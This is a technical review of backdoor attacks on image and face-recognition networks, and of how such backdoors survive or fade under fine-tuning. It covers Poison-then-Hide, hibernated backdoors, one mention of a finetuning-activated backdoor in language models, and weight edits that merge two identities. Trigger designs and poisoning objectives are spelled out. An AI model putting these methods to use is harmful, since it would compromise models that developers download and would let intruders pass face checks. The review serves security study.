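### What it costs to train everything

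The safest response to a latent backdoor would be to train all the layers, since the developer doesn't know which one the attacker chose. But Yao and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they trained more of the network on the same photographs. With too little data, a network fits the training images too closely and does worse on new ones. A similar 65-person classifier, used in the 2018 attacks on untampered public models, also lost much of its accuracy when all its layers were fine-tuned.

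The size of VGG-Face helps explain why. A developer who freezes the first 14 layers trains about 17 million weights. Training layer 14 as well adds roughly 100 million, because it connects some 25,000 inputs to 4,096 outputs. The developer in the face experiment had about 90 photographs of each person, and a company with a handful of pictures per employee would have even less data to train on.

Yao and colleagues suggest a compromise: estimate the earliest layer a realistic attacker could use and train from there. For a more systematic estimate, they propose that the developer try to insert a latent backdoor into the downloaded model and find the earliest layer that works. A developer with the skill to do this may well have the resources for it, but a more capable attacker could use an earlier layer than the developer found. Other remedies did not help much in 2019, since pruning the network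 or blurring its inputs weakened the backdoor only by greatly reducing accuracy.

### A related attack from 2020

*Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2020; a different group from the Wang and colleagues who attacked honest models in 2018) relies on the same assumption, with an attacker who knows that the developer will copy and freeze the first *K* layers. Its argument is for the case of a perfect match at layer *K*, where *e* = 0 and the lead does not shrink.

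One kind of attacker carries out a transfer-learning attack by changing the pretrained model before the developer downloads it. Another kind can also interfere with the developer's fine-tuning, and so has far more power than a malicious supplier.

The main difference from the latent backdoor is which parts of the network carry the malicious behaviour. Yao and colleagues adjusted the model's weights to match the target at one layer. Wang, Nepal and colleagues instead looked for individual neurons active enough on clean images to escape pruning, but not so active that training on clean images would change their weights much. In their tests on face data, a trigger built around these neurons succeeded 95.4% of the time, compared with 48.2% for randomly chosen neurons. They did not need the supplier's original training data because they computed substitute images from the model itself.

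Without defences, the backdoor that Wang, Nepal and colleagues put in a VGG16 face model succeeded on 96.8% of triggered images from the original dataset and on all of those from another collection. The backdoored model's accuracy on clean images was 74.2%, which was close to the genuine model's but low for face recognition. Most of the paper concerns heart recordings and brain scans, and the face results are a weaker test of a security system than those of Yao and colleagues. Wang, Nepal and colleagues also limit their warning to developers who do not fine-tune the model on large-scale data.

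### After the frozen-layer attacks

*Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) described a latent backdoor that other researchers could reproduce. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* reproduced it in models that classify digits and small images of objects, to test whether an outsider could tell which downstream models came from a backdoored source. The method picked the right source from six candidates for 19 of 27 backdoored models and 15 of 27 clean ones, which is far better than guessing but too unreliable to clear a suspect model. The sources were hard to tell apart because each backdoored source was a slightly altered copy of a clean one.

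By 2026 much of the concern had moved from face classifiers to large general-purpose vision encoders, networks that turn any image into features for many different tasks. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that users often take these encoders from third parties without being sure where they came from. Attack methods also changed, as researchers looked for ones that didn't depend on frozen layers.

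Jin and colleagues used the latent backdoor as a baseline for their own attack and fine-tuned every layer of a ResNet-50 network. On microscope images of tissue, the latent backdoor appeared to succeed 57% of the time. But the attacker's chosen answer was "no tumor", one of only two possible answers, and the model gives that answer for many images without any trigger. The flip rate avoids this problem by measuring the share of images from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class only when they carry the trigger. The latent backdoor's flip rate was 1.89% on tissue and 0.14% on aerial photographs. Neither test involved faces, but both results agree with what Yao and colleagues found in 2019 when they let the developer train the early layers.

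## When a backdoor survives retraining of the whole network

Full fine-tuning changes the layer that a latent backdoor needs to stay fixed, but it does not remove every backdoor. Some disappear within one pass through the new training data, others persist, and a few start working only after the developer fine-tunes the model.

### What clean training does to a backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean images neither rewards nor penalises the model's response to the trigger. It still changes that response, because many of the weights that produce it also process ordinary images, and fine-tuning adjusts those weights.

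Each training step shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most quickly reduces the error on a batch of clean images. Let ℓ be that error, and let *s* be the lead of the attacker's target over its nearest rival on a triggered image. The gradient ∇ℓ lists how fast the error changes with each weight, and ∇*s* does the same for the lead. One small step then changes the lead by about

change in *s* ≈ −*η* (∇*s* · ∇ℓ)

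where *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the two gradients are at right angles, their product is zero and the step leaves the backdoor as it was. If the product is positive, learning the clean task weakens the backdoor. If it is negative, the same clean training makes the backdoor stronger.

Suppose the lead starts at 4 and each step reduces it by 0.01. The backdoor stops working after 400 steps, even though no training image was related to it. In a network with millions of weights, two unrelated gradients are usually nearly perpendicular, so a single step does little damage. But a training run can have thousands of steps, and the product changes as the weights move, so the formula can't be used to predict the result of a whole run.

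Experiments measure how often the trigger works in the released model and how often it works after fine-tuning. A persistent backdoor works both times. A dormant backdoor does nothing in the released model but works after fine-tuning, so a developer who tests the model before fine-tuning it is less likely to detect the backdoor. If the trigger works neither time, the attack has failed.

### How quickly ordinary backdoors fade

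The usual test case is BadNets, an early attack that plants a backdoor through mislabelled training images stamped with a fixed pattern. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced it in *BadNets* (2017) and reported that a backdoor in a model for US traffic signs could still do harm after retraining for Swedish signs.

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues tracked the decline over time. They put backdoors into models for German traffic signs and fine-tuned the models on a much smaller set of Belgian signs. The BadNets backdoor faded slowly, but a handcrafted backdoor, made by directly editing a trained model's weights, disappeared after one epoch (one pass through the training data). The published curves follow one model for each attack. They also count any wrong answer as a success, so they give little evidence of whether one particular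 wrong answer would persist.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) report a preliminary test on faces in *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks*. They put a BadNets backdoor into a classifier for 500 people, then fine-tuned it on clean photographs. The trigger's success rate fell from 83% to 3%, while accuracy on clean photographs rose from 92% to 95%. They think the network forgets easily with only 14 photographs of each person. They used fine-tuning as a defence and kept the same 500 people, whereas a developer who adapts the network to new people also replaces the last layer.

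Other ordinary backdoors can survive retraining much better. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier of German traffic signs, the BadNets trigger's success rate fell from 94.81% to 8.80%, but a blended trigger, which the attacker mixes into the image instead of stamping on top, still worked 99.96% of the time. But *Hibernated Backdoor* (2022) reports that a blended trigger worked only 19.01% of the time after full fine-tuning. Survival clearly depends on the form of the trigger, but also on the data and the way the developer trains, so a result for one ordinary backdoor doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

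### A backdoor outside the weights

Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested a third backdoor on the traffic signs, and it survived retraining. It is built into the network's architecture, the plan of its layers and the connections between them. The attacker adds a connection that carries the original image past the early layers to a detector near the end of the network. The detector consists of fixed operations, with no weights to train. It multiplies a measure of the white pixels in a small region by a measure of the black pixels there, so the result is large only where both are present, as in a tiny checkerboard. The detector adds almost nothing to the later layers for most images, but the checkerboard makes it add numbers large enough to disrupt them.

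A trigger detector built into a network's architecture remains even when the network is trained again from scratch. Bober-Irizar and colleagues discarded the weights of all three backdoored models and retrained them on IMDB-Wiki, a face dataset. After retraining, the trigger affected the BadNets and handcrafted models no more than a model that had never been backdoored. In the network with the altered architecture, the trigger cut accuracy by a factor of eight, to the level of random guessing.

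An earlier version of the detector responded to any small white patch, which many clean images contain. If clean images keep activating the detector during training, the resulting errors can cause the other weights to adjust and cancel its effect. A trigger that almost never occurs by chance avoids this problem.

For face recognition, an architectural backdoor of this kind is better suited to causing failures than to impersonation. The attacker doesn't know the later weights, so they can't count on the trigger producing a chosen name. In the traffic-sign test, the trigger made the model give the same answer for every image, but that answer sometimes changed during fine-tuning. A targeted version would need a detector that affects some outputs more than others. The developer also has to use the attacker's version of the network, because loading the supplier's weights into a trusted copy of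 a standard architecture removes the detector.

### Making clean training protect the backdoor

A backdoor in the weights can last longer if it relies on the same neurons as the model's intended task. Zhao and colleagues' method, Venom, uses this idea. The attacker finds a few neurons near the output of a clean model that respond consistently to the target class, then trains the backdoored model so that triggered images produce the same activity in those neurons as genuine images of the target. This makes it hard for fine-tuning to weaken the response to the trigger without also weakening recognition of the target.

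In the 500-person face classifier, adding Venom to the BadNets backdoor raised its success rate after fine-tuning from 3% to 41.22%. That is less than half the 87.71% measured before fine-tuning, but it could be enough for an attacker who gets several attempts at a door. The backdoored classifier was also less accurate on clean photographs, scoring 91.53% before fine-tuning, compared with 100% for a clean classifier.

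One of Zhao and colleagues' tests on pictures of everyday objects shows the link between the two tasks more directly. The original attack left the model with an accuracy of about 1% on genuine images of the target class. Fine-tuning restored that accuracy and cut the trigger's success rate from 99.46% to 26.59%. With Venom, fine-tuning again restored the accuracy, but the trigger still worked 85.72% of the time.

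The hibernated backdoor goes further and uses clean training to switch itself on. In rough terms, the attacker tries to make the product in the formula above negative. They repeat three steps:

1. Train the model normally on clean images.
2. Adjust the weights so that the gradient from a clean image carries as much information as possible about the gradient from the same image with the trigger and the target's label. The measure is mutual information, which is high when knowing one quantity reveals a lot about another.
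3. Train on triggered images with their correct labels, which suppresses the visible backdoor.

When someone later fine-tunes the model on clean images, each step also moves the weights towards the backdoor. On handwritten digits, the trigger worked 0.16% of the time in the released model and 98.22% after fine-tuning. *Hibernated Backdoor* also reports a test on face classifiers for ten people. After fine-tuning, the trigger worked 98.20% of the time in one type of network and 98.96% in another, and accuracy on clean photographs stayed within 0.2 percentage points of a clean model's.

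The attack requires the fine-tuning data to resemble the attacker's. In the imagined scenario, the victim is a vendor who checks a generic face recognition model for employee authentication and sells it to customers, who fine-tune it with their own images. The attacker can't see those images but collects similar ones, for example from the target's social media. This is plausible for a politician or a celebrity, but less so for an employee with few public photographs. A test with ten people is also weak evidence of how the attack would perform on systems with thousands.

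*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) introduced NeuBA, which ties a trigger to a particular internal output of the model. *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) introduced FAB, which uses meta-learning to optimise a language model's weights for how it will behave after someone fine-tunes it. According to Jin and colleagues, NeuBA needs part of the network to stay frozen, while FAB, like the hibernated backdoor, needs the new task to be close to the old one.

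### Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues designed the Poison-then-Hide attack to work against a developer who fine-tunes every layer on a task quite different from the original. The attacker still has to guess the kind of task and the target class, and collects a small set of similar images.

The attacker first fine-tunes several copies of the pretrained model on these images, as a rehearsal for what the developer might do. They then compute a faint pattern *δ* that makes this sum as small as possible:

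*λ*₁ · *A*(*δ*) + *λ*₂ · (*B*₁(*δ*) + … + *B*ₖ(*δ*)) / *k*

*A* is large if the pattern produces the target's class in the original model. Each *B* is large if the pattern fails to produce that class in one of the *k* rehearsal copies. The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the balance between these terms. The resulting trigger is suited to fine-tuned models.

The attacker then poisons the pretrained model by training it simultaneously on clean images of the expected task with correct labels and on triggered images with the target's label. Extra loss terms keep the model's weights and outputs close to the original's, so that it still looks like an ordinary general-purpose model.

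Finally, the attacker hides the backdoor by training the model to reduce

max(0, *m* + *z*(target) − *z*(best other class))

on triggered images, where *z* is a class's score and *m* is a safety margin. The penalty is zero once some other class beats the target by at least *m*. The attacker then releases the model, and the developer's clean training brings the backdoor back.

In the main test, Jin and colleagues took models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and fine-tuned them to sort aerial photographs from the RESISC dataset into 45 classes. They ran five attacks, with "parking lot" as the target class, on ResNet-50, a common image network, and on CLIP, a larger encoder.

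| Attack | ResNet-50, before fine-tuning | ResNet-50, after | CLIP, before fine-tuning | CLIP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 0.01% | 87.05% | 6.11% | 60.41% |
| FAB | 97.25% | 22.40% | 99.96% | 2.01% |
| Hibernated backdoor | 6.96% | 12.30% | 2.12% | 2.10% |
| Latent backdoor | 1.27% | 2.26% | 0.74% | 1.88% |
| NeuBA (any wrong answer counts) | 97.81% | 7.46% | 98.12% | 9.29% |

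With 45 classes, a trigger that does nothing will appear to succeed about 2% of the time, because about one image in 45 shows a parking lot, the target class. FAB, the hibernated backdoor and the latent backdoor all had success rates at that level in the fine-tuned CLIP models. NeuBA's 7.46% is no better, since the fine-tuned ResNet-50 misclassified 7.43% of images without the trigger.

The 0.01% for Poison-then-Hide before fine-tuning shows that the trigger did not yet produce the target, but the model could not yet do the new task at all. It classified only 2.09% of clean aerial photographs correctly, which is no better than guessing.

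Jin and colleagues ran the rival attacks themselves and had to adapt FAB from language models to images, so the table may understate how well the rivals can perform. Their attack's advantage also disappeared when they fine-tuned a smaller network, ResNet-18, to read house numbers in photographs from the SVHN dataset. Poison-then-Hide succeeded 54.10% of the time, the hibernated backdoor 53.81% and FAB 52.33%.

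In the house-number tests, the trigger worked 59.21% of the time after fine-tuning under the default settings, and 52.35% with the suppression term switched off in the hiding stage. The backdoor's survival therefore depends mostly on the choice of trigger and the poisoning. Hiding mainly helps the backdoor get past an inspection of the released model, and neither of the two standard detectors Jin and colleagues tried flagged any of the dormant models.

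Jin and colleagues say they have not established why clean training revives the backdoor. They found that models which had learned the clean aerial task better during poisoning kept a stronger backdoor after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.54. This fits the idea behind Venom, that a backdoor lasts when it shares features with the clean task. But the model with the hibernated backdoor had also learned the aerial task fairly well, with 68% accuracy, and its backdoor still failed. The trigger matters at least as much as how well the model learned the clean task. When Jin and colleagues replaced their computed pattern with random noise, a wave pattern or a latent-backdoor trigger, fine-tuning largely erased the backdoor's effect.

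The attack's six datasets cover everyday objects, house numbers, aerial scenes and tissue samples, but not faces. Every test uses a classifier with a fixed list of classes. The results make it plausible that a backdoor in a face model could survive full fine-tuning, but they don't measure how often it would.

### Why success rates mislead

Attack success rates are most inflated when there are only two classes. In the tissue test, which used the Camelyon17 dataset, the latent backdoor had an attack success rate of 57% but a flip rate of 1.9%.

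Poison-then-Hide also looks weaker by this measure, with a flip rate of 71.81% compared with an attack success rate of 91.94%. The next best attack, the hibernated backdoor, had a flip rate of 63.26% and an attack success rate of 88.34%. Both attacks clearly worked on the tissue images, unlike the latent backdoor.

The distortion shrinks as the number of classes grows. If a face classifier is perfectly accurate and the test has the same number of photographs of each person, a useless trigger scores 50% with two people, 10% with ten and 0.2% with 500. The 98% success rates in the ten-person test of the hibernated backdoor are therefore far too high to come from this distortion, which also barely affects the 500-person test by Zhao and colleagues.

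Even a high flip rate doesn't replace testing the same trigger on a clean model. This test matters especially for Poison-then-Hide, because the attacker computes the trigger to fool clean models after fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues compare their attack with rival attacks instead of running this test.

Their data contain indirect evidence that the weights matter. In one test, the developer's training data included clean, correctly labelled copies of every image the attacker had poisoned, and the flip rate fell from 99.64% to zero. The trigger was meant to fool fine-tuned models in general, so if it worked by itself, it should have kept fooling at least some of them.

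### What decides whether a backdoor lasts

An attacker who rehearses the developer's fine-tuning succeeds if the real run ends close enough to the rehearsal. Jin and colleagues derive a limit on how far apart the two can end. Let *d* be the distance between the two sets of weights at the start, *ρ* the largest difference between the gradients of the two training tasks, *η* the learning rate, and *g* a limit on how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. After *T* steps, the distance is at most

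(1 + *ηg*)^*T* · *d* + (*ρ*/*g*) · ((1 + *ηg*)^*T* − 1)

The trigger is certain to work in the developer's model if the target's lead in the rehearsal is greater than a fixed multiple of this distance. Suppose that *ηg* = 0.01, *d* = 0.1, *ρ*/*g* = 0.05, the multiple is 2 and the lead is 1. After 100 steps the distance is at most 0.36, so the lead only needs to exceed 0.71 and the backdoor is certain to work. After 200 steps the distance could be 1.05, which would require a lead of 2.09, so the backdoor is no longer guaranteed to work. It may still work, because this is a worst case and real networks may drift apart more slowly.

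The term *ρ* stands for how much the developer's task differs from the attacker's version of it. In one test where the two differed moderately, the attacker prepared the backdoor with RESISC images and the developer fine-tuned on UC Merced, another set of aerial photographs that also has a parking-lot class. The flip rate was still 87.46% with ResNet-50 and 48.91% with CLIP.

The backdoor did not survive a change from house numbers to handwriting. Jin and colleagues prepared five models for SVHN, a set of house numbers. The flip rate was 45.22% when the developer fine-tuned on SVHN, but 0.04% when the developer fine-tuned on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The models fine-tuned on MNIST still read 99.39% of the clean digits correctly. Both datasets have the same ten classes, so sharing the attacker's labels is not enough if the images look very different. The SVHN figure somewhat overstates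 the attack's success, because the developer's data included the images the attacker had used. A face model that moves from posed celebrity portraits to dim pictures from a door camera also changes visual style, but whether that change is closer to the aerial case or to the handwriting case is an open question.

Attackers can exploit this sensitivity. A targeted version of the hibernated backdoor activates only after fine-tuning on a particular kind of image, in this case digits with white borders. When 40% or fewer of the fine-tuning images had borders, the trigger worked less than 5% of the time. At 80% it worked 57.34% of the time, and at 100% almost always. A vendor who tests the model by fine-tuning it on ordinary images would therefore see nothing wrong, but a customer who fine-tunes it on the targeted kind of image would activate the backdoor.

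Retraining on more clean data offers limited protection. In another SVHN test, the developer had about 200 times as many images as the attacker's 3,000, but the trigger still worked 55.29% of the time. Which images the developer uses can matter more than how many. When the developer's data included clean copies of a quarter of the poisoned images, the average flip rate fell from 99.64% to 45.77%, though results varied greatly between runs. With clean copies of three quarters, the average was 6.40%. An attacker who prepares a backdoor with public photographs therefore risks having it weakened if the developer trains on the same ones.

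The learning rate and the number of steps both affect how far fine-tuning moves the weights, and many small steps can move them as far as a few large ones. In *Hibernated Backdoor*, 15 epochs of fine-tuning badly damaged an ordinary backdoor even at a low learning rate. The hibernated backdoor became active at learning rates from 0.00001 to 2. At learning rates above 1, its success rate swung wildly at first but settled within eight epochs. Raising the learning rate is therefore not a reliable defense against an attacker who has planned for fine-tuning.

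Fine-tuning more layers also weakened the BadNets and latent backdoors, but not the hibernated one. In tests on handwritten digits, a BadNets backdoor still worked 44.42% of the time after fine-tuning of the last layers alone, and 20.78% after fine-tuning of the whole network. An active hibernated backdoor worked 97.12% and 98.96% of the time, respectively. In a separate test on ImageNet pictures, the hibernated backdoor's success rate rose as more layers became trainable, while the latent backdoor's dropped sharply. The researchers' explanation is that the hibernated backdoor is spread over the whole network, so training more layers activates more of it.

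LoRA, which keeps the supplier's weights and trains a small correction, made little difference to Poison-then-Hide. In one run with ResNet-18 on house numbers, the developer trained only 2.54% of the parameters and the trigger worked 54.98% of the time, about the same as after full fine-tuning.

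## How a backdoor produces a false face match

Most tests of backdoors that survive fine-tuning use classifiers, in which the attacker's target has a label. An extractor has no labels once the developer discards its classification head. To make the system accept an attacker, a backdoor in the extractor must place the attacker's embedding close to one the system has already stored.

### Why a label is not enough

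A classifier without a "none of these people" output always picks somebody, so a backdoor works if the target's score is the highest, even by a small margin. A matcher can reject everyone, so the backdoor must raise the similarity to the matcher's threshold. Suppose a trigger moves a stranger's embedding towards the company director's until their similarity is 0.20, and no other stored embedding is closer. A classifier that ranked people by similarity would identify the stranger as the director, but an office door matcher with a threshold of 0.35 would reject the stranger.

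*Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a successful attack with photographs of the actors Bruce Lee and Rowan Atkinson. The example system accepts two images as the same person if their embeddings are less than 0.25 apart. Lee's embedding is normally 1.32 from Atkinson's. Adding a checkerboard pattern to Lee's photograph reduces the distance to 0.19, so the system accepts him as Atkinson. The new embedding is also 0.87 from Lee's ordinary one, too far for the system to recognise him as himself.

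Few researchers have attempted this. Unnervik's doctoral thesis, *Performing and Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* (2024), lists eight earlier attacks on face recognition. Only one targeted a fully open-set system, and it corrupted the enrolment record, not the model. Unnervik also found that extractors were slower and more delicate to train than classifiers.

### Four aims

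An attacker who controls the extractor can aim for four results. The table compares them at the office door, where the threshold is 0.35. The similarities are invented.

| Aim | What the attacker needs in advance | Who must cooperate | Similarity normally | Similarity with the backdoor active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen attacker matches one chosen victim | Photographs of both | Nobody, but the victim must be enrolled | 0.05 | 0.60 |
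| Anyone with the trigger matches one reserved embedding | No photographs of anyone at the company | An insider, who enrols with the trigger | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| One face or trigger matches many enrolled people ("master face") | No photographs of the victims | Nobody | 0.02, 0.06 and −0.03 with three employees | 0.41, 0.38 and 0.44 |
| A person no longer matches their own record | Photographs of that person | Nobody | 0.62 | 0.03 |

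In a one-to-one attack, the trigger is meant to make one specific attacker match one specific victim. The attacker has to choose the victim before the company downloads the model. Le Roux and colleagues do not regard this as an open-set attack, because both people must be in the training data and in the working system.

In an all-to-one attack, the attacker trains the extractor to map any face with the trigger to the same region of the embedding space. They do this by adding the trigger to the faces of many people and labelling them all as one identity. No one at the company has a record in that region until an insider enrols wearing the trigger. Any number of outsiders can then wear the trigger and pass as the insider. The insider would probably have to keep wearing it too, since their bare face would not match the stored record, so ordinary-looking glasses would be a more practical trigger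 than a sticker on the cheek.

Le Roux and colleagues demonstrated all-to-one backdoors by training clean pretrained extractors further with large-margin losses. In principle, the attacker could do without the insider by training the backdoor to target a real employee's identity. A face with the trigger should then match that employee's ordinary record, but the attacker would need photographs of the employee in advance.

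A false non-match occurs when the system fails to match a person to their own record. This could help someone on a watch list walk past a camera unrecognized, or stop investigators from linking two sightings of the same person. At a locked door, it would only keep the person out.

### The limits of a master face

A master face would be the most useful of the four to an intruder, since it requires neither an insider nor a victim chosen in advance. But geometry limits how many people one embedding can match. Well-trained extractors place different people nearly at right angles to each other. If *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on are stored embeddings exactly at right angles, and *x* is any other embedding, then

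similarity(*x*, *v*₁)² + similarity(*x*, *v*₂)² + … ≤ 1

At a threshold of 0.35, each match uses at least 0.35², or about 0.12, of this total, so *x* can match at most eight people. At a threshold of 0.5, it can match at most four. Real embeddings are not spread so evenly, and according to Le Roux and colleagues, master faces exploit this unevenness. They tried to create a master face by adding a trigger to training images and shuffling the identity labels. They report that current master-face backdoors have clear limits against large-margin extractors.

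In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) attacked a system with a different kind of matcher. The system passes both photographs through the same feature network and takes the absolute difference between the two sets of features. Two additional trained layers turn these differences into a probability that the photographs show the same person. The system accepts the match if the probability is above 0.5.

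The attacker controls the training and labels some pairs of photographs "same person" when one shows the attacker and the other shows somebody else. The network learns to output a match whenever the attacker's face appears. The trigger is the face itself, so the attacker wears nothing unusual, and the backdoor also works against people who enrol later. Guo and colleagues report a high success rate with only 1% of the training pairs poisoned. They tested the attack on people absent from the training data, and it worked with photographs of the attacker that were not used in training.

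The limit of eight people does not apply to this system because its last layers can learn an exception for one face, which cosine similarity, a fixed formula, cannot do. A developer who kept only the feature network and compared embeddings by angle would discard the layers that make the decision, and the attack might fail. The 2021 results therefore provide little evidence about the extractors in current systems.

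### Testing one attacker against one victim

Unnervik and colleagues built one-to-one backdoors into FaceNet, a common face recognition network. They used a training set of almost 500,000 photographs of more than 10,000 people. For each backdoor, they picked an attacker and a victim at random. They copied the attacker's training photographs, added a trigger to the copies and labelled them as the victim. They then trained the network on the copies and the clean photographs.

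The large trigger was a checkerboard on the cheek, and the small one was a white square around a black pixel in the middle of the face. With the checkerboard, the networks misidentified the attacker as the victim in an average of 98.74% of test photographs. With the small square, the average was 39.35%, but results varied greatly between networks. Overall accuracy fell from about 86% to 84% with either trigger.

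The small trigger is harder for the network to learn because a change of only a few pixels must give the attacker's face a very different embedding. The network must do this without misidentifying anyone else.

In a broader test in his thesis, Unnervik used the checkerboard trigger with every combination of attacker and victim among 16 people, for a total of 240 networks. He counted a backdoor as successful only if four figures each reached 80%: overall accuracy, the attack success rate, recognition of the attacker without the trigger, and recognition of the victim. His results add up to 94 successes, or 39%.

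The last two checks matter because some networks accepted the attacker as the victim but no longer recognized one of the two by their normal appearance. This failure would barely affect overall accuracy in a network trained on 10,000 people, though the victim might notice if they were denied entry.

Success depended heavily on the person chosen. For each of three people, 11 of the 15 impersonation attempts succeeded, while for two others none did. Attacks worked best on people with around 100 training photographs and less well on those with far fewer or far more. Unnervik suspects that very large collections make attacks less successful because the two people's sets of photographs then differ too much in variety. By this measure, an employee with only a handful of photographs online would be a poor target.

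These success rates measure how often the network assigned a photograph to the victim's class, not how often it produced a false match at a threshold. Some photographs in the 98.74% may have been closer to the victim than to anyone else but not close enough to pass the threshold. In Unnervik's map of the embeddings from one backdoored network, the trigger moves the attacker's photographs away from their usual group and towards the victim's. This shows that the backdoor affects the embeddings, but not how often it would produce a match.

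### Editing the weights against chosen people

Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) measured false matches directly in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*. In their scenario, an attacker downloads a public extractor, changes the weights of its last layer and uploads it again as a fine-tuned version. The change requires a short calculation and some photographs of the chosen people, but no training, and the attacker does not need to put anything on their face.

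One person's embeddings point in roughly the same direction, and different people's directions are nearly at right angles. An attacker can alter the last layer so that it deletes one direction from every embedding, much as a shadow on the ground loses an object's height. To merge two people, the attacker deletes the direction that separates them. If *a* and *b* are the average directions of the two people, each with length one, the edit deletes *a* − *b*. When *a* and *b* are at right angles, both become

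(*a* + *b*) / 2

so the similarity between them rises from 0 to 1.

Photographs of the same person vary, which makes real matches weaker. Take two photographs with a similarity of 0.62, like the employee's at the office door. If the variation between photographs is random, 0.62 of each embedding's squared length lies along the person's average direction and the other 0.38 is particular to the photograph. The edit halves the 0.62 to 0.31 and leaves the 0.38 almost unchanged. A photograph of one person compared with a photograph of the other then has a similarity of

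0.31 / (0.31 + 0.38) ≈ 0.45

This similarity is above the threshold, so the system matches the two people. But the similarity between two photographs of the same person also drops, from 0.62 to 0.45, and some such pairs could fall below the threshold. Zehavi and colleagues correct for this by stretching the merged direction by a factor of about 1.41, which raises both similarities in the example to 0.62.

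To stop a person from matching their own record, the attacker deletes that person's average direction from every embedding. Only the part particular to each photograph remains, so the similarity between two photographs of that person falls from 0.62 to about zero. Other people's embeddings barely change, because one direction out of 512 accounts for, on average, about 0.2% of an embedding's squared length.

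The researchers applied both edits to two versions of FaceNet trained on different data. They set the threshold using either LFW, the standard test set, or SLLFW, a harder version that pairs different people whose embeddings are similar.

| Training data | Test set | Accuracy before the edit | Merged people accepted as one | Person fails to match themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | LFW | 99.35% | 94.82% | 97.41% |
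| CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 98.30% | 89.73% | 97.67% |
| VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 94.85% | 77.48% | 99.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 92.75% | 67.52% | 99.53% |

Neither edit lowered accuracy on other people by more than 0.2 percentage points. The two people do not have to look alike. After a merger of the actors Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, the system judged 98.47% of pairs of their photos to show the same person. Attacks on four such celebrity pairs in one model each worked at least 97.91% of the time.

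These figures are better evidence of false matches than the classification results for one-to-one backdoors, because they come from comparing embeddings against a threshold. Merging has a drawback for the attacker, who cannot switch it off. It also works in both directions, so the victim matches the attacker's record too. If both are enrolled in a system that searches the whole database, someone could discover the confusion by accident.

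Whether the edits survive later fine-tuning is unknown. In their main experiments, Zehavi and colleagues never trained an edited extractor on clean faces. They did show that an edit keeps working after further edits of the same kind. They edited one model ten times, each time so that photos of a different celebrity no longer matched each other, and no edit's success rate fell by more than about one percentage point.

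The last layer is also the one a developer is most likely to retrain. If the new training data contained both merged people under separate names, retraining would tend to undo the merger. A company is more likely to have photographs of the victim alone, or of neither person, so the network would get no specific training to tell the two apart. The edit might then survive, but this needs to be tested.

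### When the attacker passes as a legitimate user

OWASP's scenario ends with the system identifying the attacker as a legitimate user. A one-to-one backdoor or a merger best fits this scenario. Before releasing the model, the attacker must know whom to impersonate and have photographs of that person. That person must then enrol at a company that uses the model, so the attacker cannot use this method to impersonate an employee chosen only after the system is running.

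With an all-to-one backdoor, the attacker doesn't need to know the victim, but the company must first enrol a dishonest insider. The access log then records that insider as the legitimate user. Although the insider already has access, the attack still lets strangers in without their own badges and could give the insider an alibi. If staff supervise enrolment, they might also ask the insider to remove the trigger.

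A master face would require the fewest conditions to produce the outcome OWASP describes, but the successful demonstration depended on a trained matcher. Making a person fail to match their own record does not produce that outcome.

The attacker in OWASP's scenario also presents a manipulated image. That fits backdoors with a visible trigger, but a merged identity or the master key of Guo and colleagues works with an ordinary photograph, so a guard would notice nothing odd.

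The attacker may also need the victim's badge or PIN if the system uses verification, but not if it uses identification.

The company's threshold also affects how often the attack succeeds. Successful mergers dropped from 94.82% to 77.48%, which Zehavi and colleagues attribute to the stricter threshold they obtained from SLLFW. They suggest that a company could weaken the attack by choosing its threshold the same way. A system that has to meet NIST's false match rate of one in 10,000 would probably use a stricter threshold than one tuned for overall accuracy on LFW.

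### The missing experiment

None of the extractors in these results were fine-tuned after the attack. Unnervik and colleagues list later fine-tuning among the ways a company might end up with a backdoored model, but they cite the BadNets paper for this, and its evidence comes from traffic-sign classifiers. Jin and colleagues' Poison-then-Hide attack survives full fine-tuning, but it has no results for faces.

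Chen et al. (2026), in *FIDA*, put a backdoor into a face encoder that had learned from unlabelled images, then used the encoder to build classifiers for race, emotion and age. They froze the encoder while training the classifiers, so its weights kept the values the attacker gave them. The classifiers also choose from fixed lists of categories, so the study does not measure whether a person could pass as somebody else.

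No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have fine-tuned a backdoored open-set extractor on clean faces and measured how many false matches the trigger still causes. The evidence that backdoors can survive fine-tuning therefore comes from different kinds of model than the evidence that they can cause false matches.

Results from classifiers cannot fill the gap, partly because fine-tuning an extractor moves everyone's embeddings. The company has to enrol people with the fine-tuned network because embeddings from the old one are no longer comparable. This may favour an all-to-one backdoor. The insider's record and the outsider's new image both come from the fine-tuned network, so the attack can still work if the reserved region moves a long way, as long as faces with the trigger still land close together. In a one-to-one attack, the embedding of the attacker's triggered face has to stay close to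 that of the victim's ordinary face as the victim's embedding moves, but clean training does not reward keeping the two together.

A threshold can also hide how much of a backdoor remains. If fine-tuning lowers the similarity between the triggered attacker and the victim from 0.60 to 0.40, the office door still opens, but if the similarity drops further to 0.34, the door stays shut. Researchers who report only the share of successful attacks could miss the first change and exaggerate the second, so they should report the similarities as well.

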